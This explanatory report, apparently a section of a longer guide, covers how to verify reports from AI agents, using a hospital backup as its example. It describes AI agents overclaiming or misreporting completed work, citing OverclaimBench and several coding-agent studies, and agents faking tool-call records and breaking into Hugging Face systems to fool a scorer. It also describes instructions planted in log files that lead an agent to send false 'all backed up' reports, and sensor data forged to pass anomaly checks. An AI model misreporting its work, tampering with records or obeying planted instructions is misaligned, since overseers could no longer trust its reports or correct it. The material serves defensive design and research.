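The classifier had more trouble telling related models apart. For pairs of Llama models, it was right 61% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found a similar gap, with 80.4% accuracy in identifying a model's family but 49.6% in identifying the individual model. A vendor trying to save money might well switch to a smaller model from the same family.

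Some results are much better. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites earlier work that distinguished five chat systems with 97.1% accuracy, or 73.1% using formatting alone. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) reports almost perfect recognition of four named models and a group of others from political analyses they wrote in assigned roles. These tests had fewer candidates, and the models did not disguise their writing.

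Agents' reports also reveal less than essays do about which model wrote them. About 95% of the answers Modarres and colleagues collected were longer than 50 words, and accuracy fell sharply for tasks that left the model little freedom. "Backup failed, disk full" would probably look the same from any model. Even with a longer morning report, an error rate of nearly one in five could mean a false suspicion every week, so the hospital would have to judge from many reports together.

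A monitor could learn more by asking questions. According to *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, an earlier system used eight specially designed questions to identify 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. But a dishonest vendor that recognised the questions could forward them to the approved model. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) instead compares how a coding agent works, including its actions and file changes, with samples from known models. The method can return "unknown", and it provides evidence about a provider's claim but does not attest to the model's weights.

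Ordinary editing removes only some of the clues to which model wrote a text. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that classifiers trained on paraphrased or translated text did about as well as those trained on the originals, while summarising the text cut accuracy by more than 38%. Deliberate imitation is a bigger problem. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that classifiers recognised the source of 85.9% of unmodified summaries, but after targeted rewriting they attributed 60.8% to a different model that the researchers had chosen. Writing style can therefore help expose a careless substitution, but it can't replace a signature when the sender has a reason to deceive.

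### Sensors that agree on a false value

Comparing several sources seems safer than examining one because an attacker has to falsify more of them, but research on power grids shows that consistent changes can still go undetected. Grid operators take more measurements than they need so that a faulty meter will contradict the others. Suppose two lines carry 60 and 40 megawatts into a substation, and a third meter measures the total, 100. If an attacker changes only the first reading to 50, the sum no longer matches the total. If they also change the total to 90, the readings agree again.

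In 2009, Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed that the same is possible in the usual mathematical model of a grid. The meter readings *z* depend on the state of the grid *x* through a known matrix *H*, with some measurement error *e*:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*.

The operator calculates an estimate *x̂* and checks whether the difference between the actual and expected readings, *z* − *Hx̂*, is small. An attacker who wants to shift the estimate by *c* adds *Hc* to the readings. The new difference is

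(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*,

exactly what it was before. No threshold can detect this attack, because the false readings are as consistent as the true ones.

The attacker needs to know *H* and control the right meters, so the operator can protect some of them. In the small example, protecting only the total isn't enough, because the attacker can lower the first reading by ten and raise the second by ten. If any two of the three meters are secure, they determine the correct value of the third, so the operator can detect any false reading. In general, the operator must be able to calculate the whole state from the protected meters alone.

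Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* that generative models can create sensor data that obeys the laws of physics and gets past standard anomaly detectors. They also point out that a protective relay in a power grid may have to act within four milliseconds, while one method of authenticating recordings, which looks for traces of the grid's frequency, needs 15 to 20 seconds of data. They conclude from a smart-grid case study that detectors alone shouldn't make safety-critical decisions.

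The hospital can compare the size the agent reports for the pharmacy backup with the amount of data that crossed the network and the size of the file in storage. If the agent collects all three figures and passes them on, an intruder who controls the agent can make them match. The storage system and the network equipment should therefore each sign their figures with their own key and send them directly to the collector.

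## Signed reports that are false

The hospital has only its backup agent's report of what happened unless the storage system and the network equipment sign their own figures. That report can be false even if nobody has stolen a key or altered a message.

### Four ways a genuine sender can be wrong

A genuine agent can send a false report because of an error, overclaiming, false input data or instructions planted by an attacker. Overclaiming means reporting work that the agent's own records show it didn't do.

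| Cause | What happens at the hospital | Signed report | Do the agent's own records reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The agent counts eleven backup files and overlooks that one is empty | "All eleven databases backed up" | Only if they include file sizes |
| Overclaiming | The agent opens three of the copies | "Opened and tested all eleven copies" | Yes |
| False input data | The backup tool returns "success" for the pharmacy although the disk was full | "All eleven databases backed up" | No |
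| Planted instructions | A sentence in a log file tells the agent to report every backup as complete | "All eleven databases backed up" | Probably, because they include the planted sentence |

All four reports pass the collector's seven checks, because none of the checks involves reading a database. Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) gives the same result whether *m* is true or false. Attestation doesn't help either, because the approved software did send the report.

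An attacker who plants instructions doesn't need the key, and the certificate and configuration checks that Nguyen and Husain tested don't stop this attack. The attacker can also time the false report to arrive on, for example, the night they delete the good copies. If the administrator discovers the hijacking, she should doubt everything the process signed after it read the planted text.

It can be hard to tell from a false report why it is false. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "honesty bug" only for an explicit claim that conflicts with the model's own judgment at that moment. If the runtime drops a failed result before the model writes its report, the model may sincerely report a success. A log that contains a failed test proves that "all tests passed" is wrong, but it doesn't show what the model believed. An administrator whose backup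 failed has to redo it either way, but the developer needs to know the cause, because telling the model to be honest won't restore a result that the runtime dropped.

### OverclaimBench

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured overclaiming with a test called OverclaimBench, which checks only whether an agent did the work it reported and makes no claim about intent. Its five tasks include a security audit of a billing service and a review of 240 mathematical proofs. In each task, the agent must review between 100 and 519 files and write a short brief that includes how it scoped the review. All the tools work, and for the eight commercial models, all the files fit within the amount of text the model can process at once.

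Twelve models did each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three tasks, leaving 1,140 runs. A program searched the record of each run and counted a file as touched if the agent had received at least one line found only in that file. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|
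| The agent touched every file | 366 | Not applicable |
| It missed files and admitted it | 152 | 19.6% |
| It missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 27.5% |
| It missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |

The agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports from those runs were misleading, either because they made a false claim or because they did not disclose the missed files. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof file and reported that it had read all 240 in full.

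Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in 10% of its incomplete runs, and in another 66% it did not mention that the review was incomplete. A checker that looks only for false statements would miss most of these reports.

Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. One was a nightly backup job that reported success although its remote stage hadn't worked for weeks. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew that someone still had to look at the rest of the files.

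The measure of coverage is lenient, since 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines. However, Smyth and colleagues chose demanding tasks because smaller collections didn't reliably produce overclaiming, and they warn against applying the rates to all agents' work. When they repeated the judge's verdicts eight times, 91% were unanimous, so the judge is consistent but may not be accurate.

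False reports may arise because training rewards reports that look successful. OpenAI blamed this for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by giving models impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Smyth and colleagues didn't test what causes the behaviour.

### Relayed claims from subagents

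An agent that delegates work may report claims it never checked. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5, quoted by Smyth and colleagues, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

To test the effect of delegation, the researchers ran six models another 1,200 times on the same tasks. The agent had to use subagents in half of the runs and work alone in the other half.

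| | Working alone | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports among the incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, out of 600 | 276 | 183 |

Delegation made the work more thorough and reduced the total number of misleading reports by a third. But if a review was still incomplete, its reader was less likely to get a warning. That doesn't prove that delegation made the agents less candid, because the reviews that remained incomplete may have differed from the others. The drop in warnings was also clear only for the three Claude models. The GPT models were misleading in more than 90% of their incomplete reviews, with or without delegation.

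Suppose each of the hospital's eleven backup subagents sends a correct report 99% of the time and the errors are independent. Then at least one report will be false on about one night in ten, and the parent may repeat the false claim by reporting "all eleven succeeded". The signed report shows which subagent made the claim, but someone still has to check the backup to find out that the claim is false.

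### False claims in real work reports

OverclaimBench uses artificial tasks, but Yang and colleagues studied real tasks from coding-agent sessions that developers had agreed to publish. Of 435 work reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and more than half of those contained several.

A separate analysis covered 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong. Of these, 69.3% overstated success, 13.3% misreported observations, 12.4% gave faulty technical explanations, and 8.3% attributed evidence to the wrong thing. Some claims fell into more than one category. Mistakes that users rarely notice are probably underrepresented.

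Many of the false claims accompanied real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded to the wrong repository, so the developer's request was unfinished. Similarly, the hospital's agent could make a perfect copy of the pharmacy database and store it on a disk that nobody would check in an emergency.

Correcting such a problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, although half the cases took less than six minutes.

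Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to check reports. It receives the complete report and the record of the preceding work, but not the user's later complaints. It picks out the checkable claims and compares each one with the relevant part of the record. For a claim of success, for instance, it checks which requirements and conditions the agent's work covered. It then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the evidence and its reasons.

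For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. Both methods faced 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The published rates correspond to these counts:

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

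An F1 score combines the share of real cases a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, so a detector can't score well by labeling everything faithful.

In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the user had to press a button to load more entries. FaithDetector flagged the false claim, but the simple question did not reveal it. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the list of known error types and how much from the more detailed instructions. The human labels may also contain some of the same mistakes the detector makes.

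### Why the published rates differ

Two other studies give quite different figures for false reports. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of these episodes. This figure excludes false reports that the developer believed. Problems of all kinds became less frequent over time, but inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of them. Yang and colleagues took their 339 admitted claims from these episodes, so the two studies aren't independent.

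*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims of success with the state of the systems they worked on. In tau2-bench, a test of simulated customer service, an agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database contains no refund. Such false successes made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecoms. In AppWorld, a test of personal apps, the agents ran on older models, and false successes made up 75.8% of the failures in which the agent had recorded whether it had succeeded.

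The percentages have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly. The last column of the table converts them as far as the published numbers allow.

| Study | What counts as false | Published rate | Rate among all runs, reports or sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | A report that denies or omits that the agent missed files | 80.4% of incomplete reviews | 54.6% of runs |
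| Yang and colleagues | A claim that the records contradict or don't support | 37.24% of reports | 37.24% of reports |
| Tang and colleagues | A misreport that a developer objected to | 22.58% of visible disputes | About 18 disputes per 100 sessions |
| Advani, tau2-bench | A claim of success that the database contradicts | 35.6% of failures | 6.2% of runs |

The hospital can't take its own rate from this table, because none of the studies covers backup agents. But the low telecoms figure suggests that independent checks could help. In those tasks the simulated customer could also check the result, for example on their own phone. Advani thinks this may have discouraged false claims, but cautions that one such set of tasks isn't enough to be sure.

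Reports of failure may deserve more trust than reports of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, found nine unsupported final reports, all of them reports of completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion. These numbers are small, but they support acting on "backup failed" immediately and focusing most of the checking effort on "backup complete".

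### Checking "backup complete" claim by claim

A claim like "backup complete" is too vague to check. Yang and colleagues recommend that a report of success include the exact result, the conditions under which the agent checked it, the supporting record, and anything still unchecked. The hospital's agent might write: "I copied eleven databases to the main storage system by 04:52. The file sizes match its records. No test restore has been done yet."

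The collector can divide this into separate claims and ask for evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

| Claim | Evidence | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The backup includes every database | The hospital's list of databases, compared with the stored files | Database team and storage system |
| Each copy contains tonight's data | A new random marker in each database | Hospital program that runs before the backup |
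| Each file arrived whole | Its size and fingerprint | Storage system |
| A second copy exists elsewhere | A signed record of its arrival | Remote storage system |
| Staff can use the copy | A test restore | Separate test machine |

The hospital should write this list of claims itself, so that an agent can't avoid a check by not mentioning the remote copy. The collector can then mark each claim as supported, contradicted or unchecked, and any claim the agent leaves out will show up as unchecked.

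A test restore means loading a backup onto another machine to find out whether it works. For the pharmacy database, it could go like this:

1. At 00:50, a hospital program writes a new random number into the live database and keeps a copy of the number.
2. The agent backs up the database. The live database records how many prescriptions it contains when the copy begins.
3. At 05:00, the test machine fetches the file directly from storage. If the agent delivered it, the agent could substitute a better copy.
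4. The test machine compares the file's fingerprint with the storage system's record and loads the file into an empty database.
5. It starts the database, looks for the random number, counts the prescriptions, and compares a few randomly chosen ones with the live database.
6. It signs the result with its own key and sends it to the collector.

An empty file fails at step 4. An old copy lacks the random number, and a copy that stopped halfway contains too few prescriptions. But if the live database was already damaged, the backup will contain the same damage and may pass every step. The random comparison makes it harder for a hijacked agent to pass off an old copy by adding tonight's number to it, though an agent that can change the live database could still cause trouble.

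The timing of a check matters too. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) describes a safeguard that accepts a completion report only after checking the state of the affected system. In one test without it, agents sent 21 false completion reports, five of them about changes that took effect only after the 30-second deadline. The safeguard allows up to three rounds of checking and recovery, and a later success doesn't erase the missed attempt. The hospital could set a deadline of 06:00 for the remote copy and list it as unchecked until then.

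Checking the affected system works for claims about its present state. It is less useful for claims about past actions, such as "opened and tested all eleven copies", because opening a file may leave no trace on the system. Checking those claims requires a record of what the agent did.

### Choosing which reports to inspect

Suppose the hospital has time for only one test restore a night. If it goes through the eleven databases in order, a broken pharmacy backup can go unnoticed for eleven nights. By then, the script that keeps only the last seven copies could have deleted all the good ones. With two test restores a night, the hospital would test each database at least once every six nights. A safer rule is to delete an old copy only after a newer one has passed a test restore.

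A fixed order also lets a hijacked agent do proper backups only when a test is due. The hospital can instead choose the databases at random after the agent has signed its closing report, so that the agent can't adapt its claims to the choice. With one purely random test a night, the pharmacy backup still has a 6% chance of going untested for a month, so the hospital should also set a maximum interval between tests of each database.

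People should also check some reports against the evidence, because they can't rely on noticing problems in passing. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users how agents mishandle delegated tasks. The users thought the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice. These are opinions rather than measured detection rates, but they support inspecting reports on a schedule.

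The number of inspections needed depends on how common false reports are. If a share *p* of reports is false, the chance of finding at least one among *n* randomly chosen reports is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

provided the inspectors recognise it. At the 37% found by Yang and colleagues, five reports give a 90% chance. At 1%, it takes 299 reports to reach 95%. If the hospital inspects 60 reports and finds nothing wrong, it can be fairly confident only that fewer than 5% are false. It should therefore check every report that leads to something irreversible, such as deleting old copies, and sample the rest.

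### When the checker reads records that the agent wrote

FaithDetector compares a report with the record of the work, so it depends on that record being correct. Suppose the hospital's agent writes a script that prints "restore test passed" without testing anything. The printed line becomes part of the record, and a checker that reads only the output will find the claim supported.

Agents also tend to accept their own evidence. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed runs, 35 of which ended with a final report. In all 35 reports, the agent stated that it had verified every requirement. The agents didn't know the official success criteria and had made up their own checks. Three agents had noticed a discrepancy but blamed it on something other than their own work.

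Some agents have falsified records. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which tests AI models, into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. The agents expected an automated scorer to read the records of their work, and they tried ways of tampering with those records. At least 96 of about 1,300 records contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

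Even an accurate log entry may not be enough to verify a report. *AgentSWE* points out that a "completed" entry doesn't show that the system reached the intended state. The hospital should check claims about actions against records kept outside the runtime, and claims about results against the system itself.

*StateAct* (2026), a system for agents that operate computers, includes a separate checker designed for this problem. When the agent reports that it has finished, the checker receives only the original task and access to the machine. It never sees the agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping, so a persuasive account can't influence it. It has to find the result itself, and it rejects evidence that appears only in an extra file the agent created. If something is missing, the agent gets up to three chances to fix it.

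At the hospital, such a checker would ignore a file called "restore-test-passed.txt" and look at the pharmacy copy. The checker should have read-only access. If the checker is a language model, though, an attacker could plant instructions for it in the files it inspects.

### When the checker is a model that makes mistakes

Language models can be poor judges of whether an agent succeeded. Advani tested five models as judges on tau2-bench with several kinds of instructions, and even showed them the full task specification. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, and confident closing messages misled them.

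A simple program that counts words and short phrases reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen and was also far faster. But an agent could avoid detection by changing its wording, and Advani recommends such programs only for deciding which reports to examine first.

FaithDetector's much better results are consistent with this, because it used a newer model and checked individual claims against the record instead of judging a whole run. *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, also supports using a fresh checker. Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts and Codex in 70.9%, usually without looking again. A separate judge that saw only the last images the agents had already received identified 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

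Even FaithDetector missed 13% of unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 2.2% of faithful ones. The reports in its test contained about six claims each, so if its errors are independent, it would flag roughly one in eight entirely faithful reports. A second checker could reduce the share of missed claims from 13% to under 2%, but only if the two make independent mistakes, which two copies of the same model probably don't.

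Another approach, used by Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) in *MCAIR*, is to train a simple classifier on the numbers that a model computes internally at each step, to predict whether its final report will falsely claim success. The classifier did better than the language models they used as judges, and the warning signs often appeared before the report. Making the agent recheck its evidence when the estimated risk was high reduced false completion reports by an average of 40.6 percentage points. With Qwen3-8B and a prompt that urged it not to give up, the rate fell from 80.9% to 19.7%. Replacing that prompt with a request for honesty reduced the rate to 33.1% without any classifier.

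These tests used three small open models. The method requires access to the model's internal computations, so the hospital can't apply it to a model it uses over the internet, though the provider could.

The hospital can also limit the decisions it leaves to a model. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) let models label evidence by majority vote, but fixed rules determine the verdict. Before calling an agent's claim of success false, their system reruns the test's own scoring program on the saved output, because the original score may have been wrong. If it can't repeat the scoring, it marks the claim as unconfirmed. Like OverclaimBench, the system can show that a report was false but not that the agent knew it was.

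A model could match the sentences in the agent's backup report to the hospital's list of claims. A fixed rule would then mark the claim about the pharmacy backup as contradicted if the backup file is empty or the test restore fails. A person should read any sentence the model can't match.

A checker may become less reliable if developers use it to train the agent. Yang and colleagues warn that agents could learn to evade an imperfect detector instead of reporting more accurately. The hospital can share the failures it finds with its vendor, but it should keep some test restores out of any score the vendor uses for training.

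## Showing verified and unverified signals to people

By five in the morning, the hospital's collector may have checked the closing report's signature and compared its claims with the storage system's figures, but the administrator sees only a few lines on her phone. If those lines don't clearly show the results of these checks, an intruder's message can look as trustworthy as the agent's.

### Who draws the result on the screen

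Suppose an outsider plants an instruction in a log file, telling the backup agent to end every report with a green tick and the words "Verified by the hospital". The agent reads the file and complies. The dashboard displays the agent's text with colours and symbols, so the administrator sees what looks like the result of a check, although the agent wrote it. An outsider without any key could put the same words in an unsigned message.

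Email programs have for years had trouble reliably showing users whether a signature is valid. In *Spoofing OpenPGP and S/MIME Signatures in Emails (multiple clients)*, Brinkmann (2019) announced that his team could spoof signatures in 70% of the email programs they tested, including Thunderbird. The attacks exploited faults in the programs that apply the two signing standards, not in the standards themselves, as PortSwigger's *Just S/MIME and wave* explains.

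The full paper, *Johnny, you are fired!*, sorts the attacks into five classes. In one, the message imitates the part of the window where the email program shows the result of its signature check. Another exploits GnuPG, a widely used signing program that sends results and other text through the same channel, so an email program can mistake an attacker's text for a result. *Guidance on End-to-End Email Security* (Gillmor, Melnikov and Hoeneisen, 2025), the IETF's advice to email developers, still lists unsolved usability problems.

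The collector should therefore send its result to the dashboard as separate data, and the dashboard should draw it outside the box that holds the agent's text. Inside the box, the dashboard should allow only plain text, without colours, links or pictures. At 04:52 the screen might look like this:

| Part of the screen | What it displays | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Backup agent, run 311 (signature valid) | Collector |
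| Time | Signed at 04:52:10, received at 04:52:11 | Signer and collector |
| Claims | Not yet checked | Collector |
| Message | "All eleven databases backed up" | Agent |

*e mail cryptography*, a blog post on how email programs should display signatures, argues that a program shouldn't call a message signed if the signature covers only part of it or comes from someone other than the named sender. If a relay can add an unsigned "urgency" field to an agent's alert, the dashboard must not display that field as part of the signed message.

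### What email, chat and screenshots lose

When someone copies a report, they copy its text but not its verification. If the administrator forwards the closing report by email, her colleague receives only text from her and cannot tell whether the agent sent it. In a chat program, anyone who can change their display name to "Backup collector" can post the same text.

Anyone can edit a screenshot, including the collector's part of the screen. A genuine screenshot can also be out of date. One taken at 04:52 would still show the claims as "not yet checked" after the storage system had contradicted them.

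Staff should pass on the run and sequence numbers, such as "run 311, message 149", and look the message up in the collector. They should open the collector from their own saved address, since a link in a chat message might lead to an imitation. An outside inspector who can't access the collector needs the original signed message and its certificate.

Phone notifications often cut off long messages, so the collector's label has to come before the agent's text. Anyone can forge the sender of an ordinary text message, so a text should contain only a request for the administrator to open the collector's app.

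### Do people notice a missing mark?

If a dashboard marks only verified messages, the administrator has to notice a missing mark to spot an unverified one. *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people notice when a security indicator is missing. Its 67 participants, all customers of one bank, were asked to look up information in online accounts. Of these, 28 used their own accounts and 39 played the role of a fictional customer.

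The bank had each customer choose a picture, which it then displayed on the login page. Customers were supposed to enter their password only if they saw their picture. Over three logins, the researchers first removed the browser's signs of a secure connection, then removed the picture as well, and finally replaced the login page with a browser warning against continuing.

| What the customers saw | Entered the password | Among those using their own account |
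|---|---|---|
| No signs of a secure connection | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| No picture either | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| A full-page warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

The page replaced the picture with a notice that the bank was upgrading the feature. Almost everyone still logged in, even though the notice misspelled "maintenance". An intruder could use the same trick at the hospital by adding "signature service under maintenance tonight" to a forged report to explain why it has no valid signature.

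Telling role players that their character worried about password security made no measurable difference. Of those told, 12 of 17 ignored the warning page, compared with 10 of 18 of the others. People using their own accounts behaved more cautiously than the role players as a whole, so experiments with fictional risks may make people look more careless than they are.

Most participants were students, and all of them saw the clues in the same order, so the study can't show exactly how much better a warning works than a missing picture. *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images* also cautions that earlier experiments took place in settings too different from real online banking to generalise easily. The hospital should still label every unverified message explicitly rather than rely on a missing mark. It should also prevent software from acting on unverified messages, because more than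 a third of the people risking their own accounts clicked past even a full-page warning.

### How well people supervise agents

Two studies from 2026 tested people who were checking an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that made an automatic check fail, and in two it had an error that the check missed. The instructions warned that passing the check didn't guarantee correct code.

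Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had done more than the required check, but often the extra work couldn't have revealed the error. In one task, the code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the error but didn't recognise it.

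"I assumed the solution was correct," one participant explained, when the tests and the check both passed. An administrator who sees a valid signature could likewise assume that the report is correct.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 people each, using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, one participant asked the agent to order food. The cart contained two items, but the agent logged that it had added three, and the participant read the log and believed it.

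The third study introduced a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than people using the old display. These results are tentative because the study had so few participants.

Mittal and colleagues recommend that interfaces show evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or short replays, so that users don't have to rely on the agent's account. At the hospital, the file size reported by the storage system would serve as this evidence. It should appear next to the agent's claim, because an administrator who has to open another program at five in the morning may not check it.

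### How false alarms change the response

Explicit warnings lose their effect if most of them are false, as hospitals have found with patient monitors. In 2014 Barbara Drew and colleagues reported on 31 days of alarms in a San Francisco hospital's intensive care units. The monitors sounded 187 times per bed per day, and 89% of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms the researchers reviewed were false.

For a 2015 study, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed how 36 nurses in a children's hospital responded to such alarms, covering 210 hours and 5,070 alarms. Of the alarms about patients' condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the ordinary ward required no action. The more of these alarms a patient's monitor had given in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to the next one. The study was observational, so a heavy workload may explain part of the delay.

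A 1995 experiment by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton supports the same conclusion. Participants worked on a task while alarms sounded, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were genuine, depending on the group. For about nine in ten participants, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were genuine. If that held for the detector described earlier, whose flags were right about 1% of the time, staff would investigate only about one flag in a hundred.

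Constant requests for approval have a similar effect, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls "approval fatigue".

The collector should therefore investigate what it can by itself and call the administrator only when she may need to act. It should also set separate limits for signed and unsigned alerts, so that a flood of forged alerts can't use up the limit and block the genuine one.

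### Deciding what to do when a check fails

The simplest policy is to discard every message that fails a check, but this can be disastrous when the message is an alert. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes such a case. An engineer at the company, which hosts software projects, accidentally deleted about 300 gigabytes from the main database. The team then found that the storage for nightly backups was empty. The backup program had been stopping with an error because its version didn't match the database's, and the alerts about this error had been discarded because they failed a check.

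The system had sent an email about each failure, but the receiving mail server rejected these emails because they failed DMARC, a check that an email comes from the domain it names. The alerts were genuine, but nobody saw them, and the system had no other way to report a problem. GitLab restored the database from a copy that an engineer had made for a different purpose about six hours earlier. Without that copy, the company would have lost almost 24 hours of data. The site was down for about 18 hours.

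Signing faults also happen at companies that specialise in email. *DKIM Public Record issues* (Alice, 2026) describes how other servers rejected genuine mail from the provider Purelymail because its signing keys didn't match. The first complaint arrived at 09:39, but nobody asked staff with administrative access for help until 15:50. They fixed the fault 67 minutes later. A message about a broken key should go directly to someone who can repair it.

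The right response to a failed check depends on the type of signal. A status report that fails should be treated as missing, because its purpose is to reassure, and false reassurance is worse than none. An alert may still describe a real emergency even if it fails, so the collector should label it unverified and try to confirm it another way.

| What the collector finds | Status report | Alert | Who is told about the fault |
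|---|---|---|---|
| No signature, or one that doesn't match | No report | Label "sender not confirmed" and confirm | Security team |
| A valid signature from another agent's key | No report | Name the key's owner and confirm | Security team, immediately |
| A revoked key | No report | Label "possible forgery" and confirm | Security team, immediately |
| An expired certificate | No report | Give the expiry time and confirm | Team that runs the signer |
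| A time outside the permitted window | No report, but send a challenge | Label "late or wrong clock" and confirm | Team that runs the clocks and network |
| The key service is unreachable | Hold until the check succeeds | Check against saved keys, label "key status unknown" and confirm | Team that runs the key service |

When a message is treated as "no report", the heartbeat timer keeps running and the script that deletes old backups doesn't count a success. If a certificate expires at 02:00, the missing-heartbeat alarm will therefore go off within about two minutes, even though the agent is still working. The alarm should show that heartbeats are arriving with an expired certificate. Otherwise the administrator may restart a healthy backup.

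Clock errors can look like replays. If one agent's timestamps are wrong, a prompt reply to the challenge shows that the agent is still running. If every agent's clock appears to be wrong at once, the collector's clock is more likely at fault.

During an outage of the key service, the collector may miss a recent key revocation. That is an acceptable risk for an alert, which only prompts a person to look. The hospital can wait until the service is back before accepting a success report that would let the script delete an old copy. Audit records that fail a check belong in storage with a note of the failure, since an inspector may need them as evidence.

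*e mail cryptography* suggests showing a broken signature the same way as a missing one. This also makes sense for the administrator, who has to confirm the alert in either case. But the security team needs to know which occurred, because a missing signature may come from a faulty setting, while a broken one shows that the message changed after signing or that someone attempted a forgery.

The second route has to be independent of the first. If both pass through the same relay, whoever controls that relay can forge the alert and its confirmation. The hospital also has to choose the second route in advance, because the forger may answer a phone number given in the suspicious message.

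### An unsigned failure alert at 3 a.m.

At 03:00 the collector receives an unsigned message: "Pharmacy backup failed, disk full. Delete last week's copies to make room." The signer may have crashed, leaving the runtime to send the alert unsigned, or an outsider may have sent it to get someone to delete the good copies.

The collector labels the message "sender not confirmed" and blocks all automatic deletions. It then queries the storage system over a separate connection to check how much space is left and whether the pharmacy file is still growing. The storage system signs its response with its own key.

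| Answer from the storage system | What the collector does |
|---|---|
| The disk is full | Calls the administrator and includes the storage system's figures |
| There is space, and the file is growing | Lets her sleep, informs the security team, and checks again 15 minutes later |
| The answer doesn't explain the alert, or none arrives within two minutes | Calls the administrator and tells her what it couldn't confirm |

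If the phone rings, she logs in through her usual address and looks at the disk herself. She doesn't delete last week's copies on the message's instruction alone. She can move other files or add storage, and neither does much harm if the alert is false.

Waiting two minutes for confirmation does little harm here, because the pharmacy backup takes about 14 minutes and the pharmacy doesn't open until eight. For an unsigned alert about the blood bank's refrigerator, the collector should call someone immediately and check the temperature in the meantime, because an unnecessary call does less harm than losing the blood.

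### A signed success report that the storage system contradicts

On another night, the closing report arrives at 04:52 with a valid signature: "All eleven databases backed up." A minute later, the storage system reports, also with a valid signature, that the pharmacy file is empty. The person monitoring them can't tell from the signatures which report is right.

The collector changes the claim's status from "not yet checked" to "contradicted by the storage system" and displays both statements. It also stops the script from deleting an old pharmacy copy. It then queries the storage system again with the exact file name, because the system may have measured the file too early or measured the wrong one.

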